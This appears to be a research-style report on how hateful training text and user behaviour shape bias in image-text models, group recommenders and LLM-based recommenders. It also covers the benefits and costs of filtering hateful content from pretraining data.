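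The high rates partly reflect the choice of descriptions. Seven of the eight were insulting when applied to a person, and the eighth, "a photo of a human being", is something few people would write under a portrait. The photographs, with their plain clothes and blank expressions, may also have resembled police mugshots, whose captions often mention crime. These factors could help explain why ViT-L-14 classified 61% of white men as criminals. They don't easily explain the differences by race, since the clothes, expressions and descriptions were the same for everyone.

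#### Were hateful captions responsible?

The comparison doesn't show that hateful captions caused the change. LAION-2B has a slightly higher rate of them, but is also larger and less strictly selected. Birhane and colleagues compared finished models and never varied the captions alone. The captions also can't be the whole explanation, because the same two datasets had opposite effects on the rates in large and small models. A proper test would be to remove only the hateful captions from LAION-2B and retrain the same model.

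Girrbach and colleagues found an excess of crime-related words in LAION-400M's captions for people they labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, so ordinary news captions could produce much of the association.

Later training can add to the problem. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested CLIP models adapted to several languages. Each linked crime to particular groups more unevenly than the English model it was based on. In Spanish, one model became better at finding the right image for a text, but its measured racial skew in crime associations rose from 0.26 to 3.39.

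The best evidence that captions shape these models concerns gender. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", and calculated how often each appeared in LAION-400M captions for images of women rather than men. They then measured how strongly CLIP models associated the same words with women. A linear fit on the caption frequencies explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words in the models' associations, depending on which photographs they used for the test. Results for the image generator Stable Diffusion were similar. This correlation doesn't prove that the captions caused that share of the bias, but it is hard to explain if models are unaffected by how often words and groups occur together. The results for race were inconclusive because the test words appeared too rarely with images of non-white people.

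## What do recommendation models learn from hateful groups?

A recommender can learn from what members of a hateful group write and from what they do, such as which other groups they join. Facebook's researchers found that the platform's recommendations accounted for most joins to extremist groups, and a recommender can produce that result by learning from behaviour alone. Language models that rank posts also favour some authors over others based on text, but studies so far haven't shown that hateful training text is the reason.

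### Recommending groups by shared members

One of the simplest ways to recommend groups is to compare their membership lists. Give each group a list of numbers with one position for every user of the platform, and write 1 if that user is a member and 0 if not. The cosine similarity of two such lists is

sim(A, H) = |A ∩ H| ÷ √(|A| × |H|)

where |A| and |H| are the numbers of members in each group and |A ∩ H| is the number of people who belong to both. The similarity is 0 if the groups share nobody and 1 if they have exactly the same members.

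Suppose hobby group A has 200 members. The recommender compares it with a hateful group, H, and a neutral group, B.

| Group | Members | Members also in A | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (hateful) | 50 | 20 | 20 ÷ √(200 × 50) = 0.20 |
| B (neutral) | 400 | 40 | 40 ÷ √(200 × 400) = 0.14 |

The recommender will suggest H to the other members of A before it suggests B, although twice as many of A's members belong to B. It ranks H higher because 40% of H's members are also in A, compared with 10% of B's. The recommender has not processed any hateful text, and it cannot distinguish H from a small, enthusiastic club for the same hobby.

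A recommender that only counted shared members would put B first here, but it would also suggest the platform's largest groups to nearly everyone. Developers divide by group size because they usually want to recommend smaller groups that suit a particular person, and a hateful group that recruits from one hobby looks like one of those.

Recommendations can also strengthen the pattern that produced them. If the recommender shows H to the 180 members of A who aren't in H, and 18 of them join, H has 68 members, 38 of them in A. The similarity between A and H rises to 38 ÷ √(200 × 68), or 0.33, and H's lead over B more than triples.

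Banning H doesn't remove everything the recommender learned from its members. Suppose a local history group, C, has 100 members, and 12 of them are also in the hobby group, A. Ten of those 12 belong to H, and nobody else in C does. The similarity between A and C is 0.08. If the platform deletes H but keeps its members' other memberships, the similarity stays at 0.08. If it also removed those members' records, the similarity would fall to 2 ÷ √(180 × 90), or 0.02, so most of the apparent connection between A and C came from members of H.

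Real recommenders use many more signals, and Facebook doesn't publish its formula, so its recommender may have worked differently.

### Extremist groups on Facebook

The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher and sociologist. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) described it in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Lee found extremist content, much of it racist, in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret.

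The presentation said that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this came from the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. Other employees told the newspaper that the problem wasn't unique to Germany or to groups.

This is strong evidence that the recommender helped extremist groups grow, because Facebook can record how each person arrived at a group. But the 64% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people join ordinary groups through recommendations. A share of 30% would mean that something about extremist groups made them benefit more than ordinary groups, while a share of 64% would mean that the recommender worked the same way for both. Some people who joined through a recommendation would have found the group anyway. The reported findings don't show whether the recommender relied on shared members, the text of posts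 or something else.

#### A few very active users

A few people can supply much of the behaviour that a recommender learns from. Lee found that hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on the German groups. Across Facebook, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts also influenced the ranking algorithms more than someone who engaged with 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average.

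A Facebook team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe proposed "Sparing Sharing", a change to reduce the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Facebook's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, worried that it would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. According to people briefed on the decision, Mark Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%.

That proposal concerned posts in the News Feed, not group recommendations, but the problem is similar. A hateful group whose members are online all day can influence a recommender well out of proportion to its size, just as a group that writes many of the sentences about a minority can strongly influence a language model.

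#### What Facebook changed

Facebook objected to the Journal's article in a reply by Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, titled *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). Rosen wrote that the company had invested heavily in reducing polarisation, and that it stops recommending groups that repeatedly share posts that break its rules or that fact-checkers rate false. He didn't dispute the 64% figure in his reply.

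That August, Facebook's data scientists told executives that about 70% of the 100 most active US civic groups were unsuitable for recommendation because of problems such as hate, misinformation, bullying and harassment. Civic groups mostly discuss politics and related issues. Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul* that most of the groups in the presentation were private. The data scientists also wrote that Facebook's existing systems weren't dealing with the problem.

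Before the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily stopped recommending civic groups. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, it made the change permanent, extended it to health groups, and said it would not promote any group during its first 21 days.

The 21-day delay addresses a weakness of recommending groups by shared membership. If the members of a banned group all join a new one, the new group immediately has the same overlap with other groups as the original did. The delay gives moderators time to find the new group before the recommender can promote it.

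Such groups can also grow without recommendations. A group called "Stop the Steal", which organised protests against the election result, gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without any promotion by Facebook's algorithms. Administrators could also send large numbers of invitations, which Facebook later limited. Each accepted invitation adds a membership record, so growth that begins without a recommender can still affect its later recommendations.

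Facebook identified civic groups partly from their titles, descriptions and posts so that it could keep them out of its recommendations. Analysing text can therefore prevent mistaken recommendations that would result from using membership data alone. However, the leaders of some large political groups told members to put their most outrageous material in comments on other posts to confuse automated moderation.

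#### Audits after the pledge

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, paid a panel of US Facebook users to share data from their accounts. Its *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) found that 12 of the 100 groups recommended most often to the panel in December 2020 were political. Facebook blamed technical problems.

The results improved after Zuckerberg promised to make the change permanent. According to The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021), only one of the top 100 groups was political between February and June 2021. But just under a third of the 2,315 panellists still received at least one recommendation for a group that supported a politician or party.

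Facebook replied that even if all the groups identified were mistakes, they made up only 0.2% of those recommended to the panel, and that it had suggested over 75% of them to only one person. These figures are compatible with The Markup's. Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 different groups to the panel, and 0.2% of that is roughly 900. A small error rate can affect many people when a recommender makes so many suggestions.

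Most of the political groups weren't hateful, and many supported a mainstream politician, so the audit is mainly evidence of how well Facebook could keep a category of groups out of its recommendations. The Markup searched group names for politicians and parties, so it would have missed a hateful group with an innocent name. In a separate search, it found that Facebook had recommended a private group of 57 people called "Northern New York militia", whose description called for revolution.

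#### Political recommendations return

Meta has since relaxed its rules on hateful posts and its policy on political recommendations. Ortutay (2025) reported the first change in January 2025, in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*. Fewer posts now break the rules, so if the policy Rosen described still applies, a group can publish more hostile material before Meta has grounds to stop recommending it.

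Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company will treat political content more like other content. Meta may now recommend it in several places, including "Groups You Should Join", one of the two features Lee identified in 2016. An earlier version, *Approach to political content*, didn't list that feature. The update doesn't mention the 2021 pledge but appears to reverse it, at least for political groups.

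There doesn't seem to be a public audit of Facebook's group recommendations from 2025 or 2026. The Anti-Defamation League has examined hateful content on Instagram and warned that looser moderation could make the app a hub for hate and antisemitism, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. That report covers what people can find on Instagram, not which groups Facebook suggests. Measuring the effect of the September 2025 change would require a new panel like The Markup's.

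### Advertising categories made from profiles

Facebook's advertising system also took hateful categories from users' profiles. In September 2017, ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters* reported that advertisers could target a category of users called "Jew hater". Some users had apparently listed such phrases as a field of study, an employer or an interest, and Facebook automatically turned the entries into categories.

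The "Jew hater" category contained 2,274 people, too few for Facebook to sell an advert aimed only at them. Facebook's system suggested adding "Second Amendment", the US constitutional right to bear arms, which would have increased the audience to 119,000. ProPublica instead added several Nazi-related categories and supporters of a far-right German party. Facebook approved all three test adverts within 15 minutes, and they reached 5,897 people.

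Facebook said that few advertisers had used the categories, that it had removed them, and that it would build better safeguards. It also temporarily stopped advertisers from targeting people by their profile entries (Vanian, 2017). ProPublica had said that an algorithm created the categories, but Facebook said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says* that there was "no algorithm involved". The two disagreed mostly about the word "algorithm", since both described an automatic process that copied users' entries into a menu for advertisers.

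The "Second Amendment" suggestion is more relevant to learned associations than the copied profile entries, because copying doesn't require a model to learn anything. ProPublica presumed that Facebook's system had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and antisemites. If so, the system had linked a much larger group with antisemitism based on the profiles and behaviour of 2,274 people. But the system may have suggested the category just because it was large and popular in the United States. A proper test would be to enter many harmless categories of similar size and record how often the system suggested "Second Amendment" for them.

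### How language models enter recommendation

The text of posts can influence a recommender in several ways. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model summarises what a user likes, reorders a list that another program has chosen, writes the recommendations itself, or explains them. A language model can also supply embeddings to a conventional recommender.

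Pretraining text can affect recommendations this way even on a platform with no hateful groups, much as web text lowered Speer's scores for Mexican restaurants. Ma and colleagues call this kind of problem "linguistic and knowledge bias" and distinguish it from bias that comes from users' behaviour.

A recommender can be unfair to its users or to the creators of the posts it ranks. Ma and colleagues found that researchers rarely study social bias against creators, partly because they seldom know the creators' race, religion or other characteristics.

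### Whose posts do language models choose?

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had answered a survey about their gender, age, race, politics, education, income, marital status and religiosity. Earlier studies had mostly guessed such characteristics from people's profiles or writing. Guessing from writing is a particular problem because the same words could affect both the guess and the recommendation.

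The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are no longer the companies' leading models. In each trial, a model received 100 posts from about the same time and chose 10. The instructions asked for posts that were popular, engaging, informative, controversial or interesting to a general audience, or simply told the model to rank the posts.

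They also varied what the model knew about each post:

- the text only
- the text and information about the author's account, such as the number of followers
- the text and the post's likes and retweets
- the text with both kinds of platform data
- all of this plus the author's survey answers

Three models, six objectives and five levels of information give 90 combinations. The researchers ran each combination on the same 100 sets of posts, so differences between combinations can't come from the choice of posts. They measured how much the models favoured a group of authors by

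skew = group's share of recommended posts − group's share of rejected posts

A skew of −2 percentage points could mean, for example, that the group wrote 9% of the rejected posts but only 7% of the recommended ones.

#### Text alone

The models were much more likely to recommend posts about news and social issues. When the researchers asked only for a ranking, the share of these posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among rejected ones. The models were also more likely to recommend longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and tended to reject posts that mentioned another user.

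These preferences affected which authors' posts were shown. News and social issues made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 or older but 15.3% of those by people aged 18 to 24, so a model that favours news will also favour older authors, even without data on age. The skew was +3.5 points for authors aged 65 and over and −2.7 points for those aged 25 to 34.

All three models under-represented Black authors, whose share of the recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected posts. Only 8.6% of the authors were Black, so if they wrote a similar share of the posts, their share was between about a fifth and just under a third lower among the recommended posts than among the rejected ones.

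The choice of objective made a large difference for some groups. Posts by men had an 11.5-point advantage when the researchers asked for controversial posts, but almost none when they asked for popular or engaging ones. In the "controversial" instruction, they asked for posts that were thought-provoking or would lead to debate, which a platform could reasonably want.

#### Engagement data and stated identity

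Likes, retweets and follower counts generally widened the existing differences. The table gives the median skew across models and objectives, in percentage points, with text alone and with all available information.

| Authors | Text alone | Text, platform data and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Right-leaning | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Republican | +1.3 | −2.5 |
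| Highest income bracket | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| High-school education | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Platform data caused most of these changes. Adding the authors' race, gender and other characteristics to that data had comparatively little further effect. The disadvantage for Black authors barely changed at any stage, so it came almost entirely from the text. Platform data reduced the advantage older authors had gained from their writing.

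Engagement data matters because it records whom people have paid attention to before. When the models used only text, the accounts behind recommended posts had an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for rejected posts. When the models could also use likes and retweets, the average for recommended posts rose to about 116,000. A few very popular accounts inflate these averages, since the typical account had only 133 followers, but the models clearly favored accounts with more followers, and did so more strongly with engagement data.

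Each source's share of the total skew depended on the objective. For controversial posts, text accounted for 72% and platform data for 15%. For engaging posts, text accounted for 29% and platform data for 58%. Hiding authors' identities would therefore do little to make these rankings more equal. Removing engagement data would help much more for some objectives than for others.

#### Do the models dislike particular authors?

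The preference for certain topics and styles explains part of the skew. Pagan and colleagues compared authors from different groups while controlling for features of their posts, including topic, length, toxicity and sentiment. With these controls, 25 of the 78 statistically significant differences between groups were no longer significant, and the median difference shrank by about a third.

The disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only for Claude. For the other two models, topic and style may be enough to explain it. But with only about 86 Black authors, the study could easily have missed a smaller remaining difference.

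Dialect might account for some of what remains unexplained. Language models judge people who write in African American English more harshly. The researchers didn't measure dialect, but they did ask the models to guess authors' characteristics from single posts. Claude recognised only 17% of Black authors as Black, and the other models usually refused to answer. This makes deliberate discrimination by race less likely, but a model can respond to a dialect even if it can't identify the author's race.

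These results don't establish a connection with hateful groups. The study didn't vary the models' training data, and most of the posts were mild, with an average toxicity of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. A preference for long news posts could come from newspapers in the training data, from post-training, or from the word "relevant", which appeared in every instruction.

The results suggest another way hateful groups could benefit. Their posts about immigration or crime are often negative, opinionated and concerned with social issues, which are the qualities these models favoured. A ranking model might promote such posts even if it had never trained on hateful text, though post-training might make it reject them. Pagan and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

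Their experiment also differed from a real platform because the models didn't know who would read the posts, had no record of earlier recommendations, and couldn't learn from how people reacted. The people who wrote the posts were older and more politically centrist than Twitter users in general. The percentages may therefore not apply to a real feed, but the basic finding that models can produce unequal visibility from text alone doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

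### What models recommend when they know little about a user

Recommenders probably rely on stereotypes most when a user is new, because they have no clicks or purchases to learn from. In this situation, known as the cold-start problem, a language model may have only a few words about the person.

Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, gave Google's small Gemma 3 models a list of 500 films and asked them to choose 20 for a user. Sometimes the prompt described the person with a single attribute, such as "a girl" or "a Muslim". The researchers compared the resulting list, Iₐ, with the list for a user about whom the model knew nothing, I₀:

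difference = 1 − |Iₐ ∩ I₀| ÷ |Iₐ ∪ I₀|

This is 0 if the lists contain the same films and 1 if they have none in common. The average for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was 0.55, which corresponds to about 12 shared films out of 20.

Action films made up 35.0% of that model's suggestions for a user with no description, 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". The shares were 32.0% for "a male" and 18.0% for "a female". Describing the user as female therefore changed the share of action films much more than describing the user as male did.

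When the user was not described, 91.3% of the films the 12-billion-parameter version recommended were Western. The figure was 85.3% for "a Muslim", 22.0% for "a Japanese", and 96.0% for "an African", which was higher than the default. Andre and colleagues attribute the Western default to training on mostly English text, but the list of films matters too. If 80% of the 500 films were Western, 91.3% would reflect a fairly modest preference.

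When the researchers added that the user was a fan of action films, most of the recommendation lists became more similar to the default. A platform could therefore reduce this kind of bias by asking new users what they like. Making the model larger was less reliable, because the 12-billion-parameter version was more sensitive to personal attributes than the 4-billion one for both films and music.

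Religion can affect recommendations more than gender does. Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, with requests from fans of particular directors and musicians. They measured how similar the recommendations for fans of each religion or gender were to those for a fan with no other description. For films, the gap between the most and least similar religious groups was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 between men and women. For music, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.04.

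We can't tell from these gaps whether anyone got worse recommendations. As Ma and colleagues point out, different groups may have different tastes, so a different list isn't necessarily unfair. A Hindu user may welcome more Indian films. It is harder to defend recommending fewer action films to a girl when the model has no other information about her, though even that could match average preferences.

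#### Job recommendations

Stereotypes matter more when the recommendations are for jobs. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) took the real application histories of 300 people from the job site CareerBuilder, gave three small language models ten jobs from each history, and asked for five more job titles. Then they repeated the request, replacing "this user" with a pronoun such as "her" or a description such as "a senior citizen".

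Age had a much greater effect on the recommendations than gender. For Gemma 2, similarity to the neutral recommendations differed by 0.57 between the age-related descriptions and by 0.06 between the pronouns. Rotar and colleagues suggest that developers may have put more work into reducing gender bias.

The study also provides some evidence of harm, because the researchers knew which jobs people later applied for. Gemma 2's score for matching those jobs fell from 0.44 to 0.40 when its input identified the person as a senior citizen, even though the history was the same. The model apparently relied less on that history and more on an assumption about age.

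Telling the models to avoid bias often reduced the differences. In the best case, variation between age groups fell by 74% for Llama 3.1. But such instructions can overcorrect by making a model give more weight to the characteristic it is supposed to ignore. In a parallel test on news, models told to be fair about gender recommended a disproportionate amount of news about women to users described as "her".

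None of these studies traces a recommendation to hateful text. Assumptions about older workers and girls' taste in films are common in ordinary writing, so recommendations that reflect them are weak evidence of what models learn from hateful groups in particular.

### The missing experiment

To show that hateful text biases recommendations, researchers would need to vary the amount of it in pretraining and then measure a recommender built on the resulting model. None of the studies above did this, and such an experiment may not exist. The link is therefore inferred from two separate findings. Removing toxic sentences from a small language model's training corpus made the model less biased, and associations from web text lowered the ratings of Mexican restaurants. These effects could plausibly combine, but fine-tuning on clicks could weaken the associations before they affected any recommendation.

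*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu, 2026) describes the closest experiment. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of a language model to recommend films, changing only how they prepared the data. Balancing the examples by users' age reduced some of the differences in recommendation quality between age groups, with little loss of overall quality. Balancing by gender made the recommendations worse without improving the gender measures. This shows that training data can affect a recommender's fairness, and that a correction that seems sensible can fail. But the data was about films, and the researchers changed the fine-tuning examples rather than the pretraining text.

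A direct test could reuse the two models already proposed for measuring a language model's bias. One is trained without a hateful group's posts, and the other without an equal number of harmless sentences about the same minorities. Both would then rank the same posts by authors whose backgrounds are known, as in the study by Pagan and colleagues. If removing the hateful posts made minority authors more visible than removing the harmless sentences did, the hateful text would be the likely cause of the difference.

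The equivalent test for behavioural data would take much less computing, because it wouldn't require pretraining a language model. A platform could delete the records of a hateful group's members, retrain its group recommender, and compare the new suggestions with the old ones. Because removing any very active users would change the results, it should also retrain a separate version without the records of equally active people from ordinary groups. On Facebook, only Meta could run this test.

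## Does filtering out hateful content work, and what does it cost?

Filtering toxic text out of a training corpus makes a language model write less toxic text. It also makes the model somewhat worse at recognising toxicity, and common filters delete a lot of harmless writing by and about minorities. A filter weakens the hostile associations a model learns about a group of people only if it removes a larger share of the hateful mentions of that group than of the other mentions. Developers rarely publish either figure.

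### How the main filters work

A site blocklist removes every page from the web addresses on it. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content filter for a Common Crawl snapshot, based on a blocklist that schools also use to control what pupils can open. People and automated programs keep adding to the list, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Filtering with a blocklist is fast because the filter doesn't have to process any text, but it covers only sites that people or programs have already found.

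A word-list filter deletes any document that contains a listed word. The list that Google used for C4 originally kept obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex", so the filter deletes pages about sex education as well as pornography.

A toxicity classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those above a cut-off. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model whose developers trained a separate classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. If about 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence, as in the English audits, then at least 94% of the documents such a filter removes do not promote either, though some will be abusive in other ways.

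Newer classifiers are better suited to web pages, but their test results can be misleading. Mendu and colleagues trained one called HarmFormer on pages that their GPT-4o tool had labelled. Its F1 score was 85%, but the tool had labelled the test pages too, so the score measures how well HarmFormer matches the tool's labels. The tool found only 61% of the pages that experts had identified as hateful or violent.

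A quality classifier is trained to distinguish text that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from random web pages. A filter then removes the pages least like the good text. The classifier isn't trained to detect hatred, though a developer might expect abusive pages to resemble Wikipedia less than other pages do.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and grouped the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight types. Four are the filters above. The other four are to use only authoritative sources, to start from selected documents such as links that Reddit users upvoted, to have people help choose or label the data, and to follow an internal safety policy. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, didn't mention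 any of these.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude from reading developers' reports, not from a yearly count, that developers now disclose less about their filters than they used to. Google published enough about C4 for outsiders to compare versions with and without the word list. More recent reports often follow a standard documentation template but describe the filters only in general terms. Google's report on its Gemma model, for instance, mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content", without further detail.

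Leading AI companies had the same problem, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Several had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

The filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, mentions the automated removal of sexual content and personal data but gives no cut-offs or amounts, and it leaves detection of individual harms to future work. *Apertus* is an exception because its developers published both the 5% rule and the classifiers. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a company's filter removes hateful posts, harmless posts about the same people, or both.

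### What toxicity filters do to a model

The most extensive public test is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the data at a time. The study started with a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, scored every document with Perspective API, and removed those above a chosen score. It then measured how much toxic text each model wrote and, after fine-tuning, how well the model recognised toxicity and answered questions on other subjects. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered data.

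| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on C4's list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
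| The least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but deleted 39% of the data. The word list deleted 21% of the data for about the same benefit that the classifier achieved by deleting 14%.

The loss in recognising toxicity is larger than average on difficult posts. With the strictest filter, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on a set that people had written to fool classifiers, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on an easier set. Similarly, extra training on abusive posts helped HateBERT more with hate speech than with offensive language in general.

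A company building a moderation classifier may therefore need different training data from one building a polite chatbot. The researchers suggest prioritising a model's ability to recognise toxic content during pretraining and suppressing toxic output afterwards. This fits the later finding that a model trained partly on 4chan was easier to detoxify.

These experiments used Perspective API both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' output, so any hostility it can't detect would have been missed both times. The smaller changes may also be noise. The unfiltered model scored 91.2 on one recognition test in the toxicity experiments and 93.1 in the quality experiments, a larger difference than most of the filters made.

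The study measured toxicity, not whether the models treated groups differently. Its closest test of bias used prompts designed to elicit biased text about gender, race and religion. With the strictest filter, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2%, but a politely worded stereotype would not have counted as toxic. The experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, in which deleting toxic sentences made a small model less biased, is better evidence on bias.

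#### Quality filters can make things worse

Quality filters improved the models' answers to most kinds of questions but increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, which surprised the researchers. Books may partly explain the increase, because they score highly for quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern in the text itself. They built two quality filters, one modelled on Wikipedia and one on OpenWebText, the copy of GPT-2's training data. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after filtering, by about a quarter with the OpenWebText filter. A developer who relies on a quality filter to remove hateful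 text may end up increasing its share of the data.

#### Newer tests

Maini and colleagues combined filtering with several other measures in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages for safety from 0 to 5, using two classifiers and taking the more severe score to miss as little as possible. They worried that deleting pages would lose useful information, so they had a language model rewrite many of them. One page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. The researchers also added examples of refusing harmful requests and tagged harmful passages.

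Attempts to get harmful answers from the model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. The model had a package of changes that included filtering, so the drop can't all be attributed to filtering. The figure also measures whether the model complies with dangerous requests, and a model could refuse them all while still rating Muslim job applicants lower than others.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried rewriting alone. They fine-tuned a small model on hateful statements, then had a larger model rewrite the same statements while making the words that the small model favoured less likely. They generated several versions of each and chose one by

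score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

where λ sets how much weight low toxicity gets. They then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten text and had each continue a prompt 25 times. With GPT2-XL, an old model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

That is a large improvement, but the same classifier, Detoxify, chose the rewritten statements and scored the results. Rewrites also score higher under the formula if they keep the original meaning, so a hostile association could survive in politer words, as may have happened in the rewriting test by Trhlik and colleagues. The models had already finished pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the pretraining corpus.

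### Can filtering keep a model from learning a stereotype?

The best evidence that filtering can have a lasting effect comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build a model that knows little about biological weapons and can't easily learn about them later. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents relevant to the topic.

Their filter works in two stages:

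1. Check every document against a list of technical terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need any further check.
2. Pass the rest to a classifier, which decides whether each is really about the unwanted subject or just ordinary biology.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every document the list had caught, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

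The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, in some tests no better than guessing, but about as well on other subjects. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, equivalent to some 25,000 papers according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models that had learned the material and then had post-training to suppress it. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it didn't teach the filtered models the missing material.

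O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the same isn't true of prejudice. They distinguish precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, from propensities such as writing toxic text, which don't require it. A model can't work out the contents of virology papers it has never seen, but it can produce an insult by combining ordinary words.

O'Brien and colleagues have some evidence for this distinction, though they present it as a hypothesis. When they tested models from Maini and colleagues' project, the filtered models were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning, and could still give harmful answers when a prompt included several bad examples. Their tests covered toxicity and harmful requests but not stereotypes.

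A stereotype about a small minority seems to fall between the two. If most of the hostile sentences about that minority come from a few identifiable communities, a filter could remove most of them, as with technical knowledge. The stereotype linking Muslims with terrorism is different because it also appears in news, fiction and political speeches.

Even a rare stereotype is much easier to relearn than virology. A few repetitions of a three-word claim like "They steal children" might be enough to teach it, whereas no single sentence can teach someone to modify a virus. I therefore expect filtering to weaken the stereotype in a model but not to prevent the model from learning it later.

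Filtering also can't stop a model from using text it is given after training. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Grok 4 picked up the "MechaHitler" meme in a similar way, from a search.

### What filters delete by mistake

#### C4's word list

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 with and without its word-list filter and compared the two versions. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the tokens, because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

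Researchers sorted 100,000 of the documents the filter deleted into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

Terms for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with deletion than terms for race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sample was offensive or sexual, though, so the deletions could weaken a link between "lesbian" and pornography while also removing useful text about lesbians' lives.

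The list also had very different effects on different dialects. A program that estimates dialect from vocabulary gave these deletion rates:

| Dialect the document most resembles | Share deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The program had learned from tweets, so it may have misjudged many web pages, but a sevenfold difference is hard to dismiss. Still, the list isn't the main reason African American English is rare in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of the documents that remained, which implies only about 0.11% before the list removed any.

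Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists on web corpora.

#### Mentions of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified the people named in each sample, looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. They use "postcolonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

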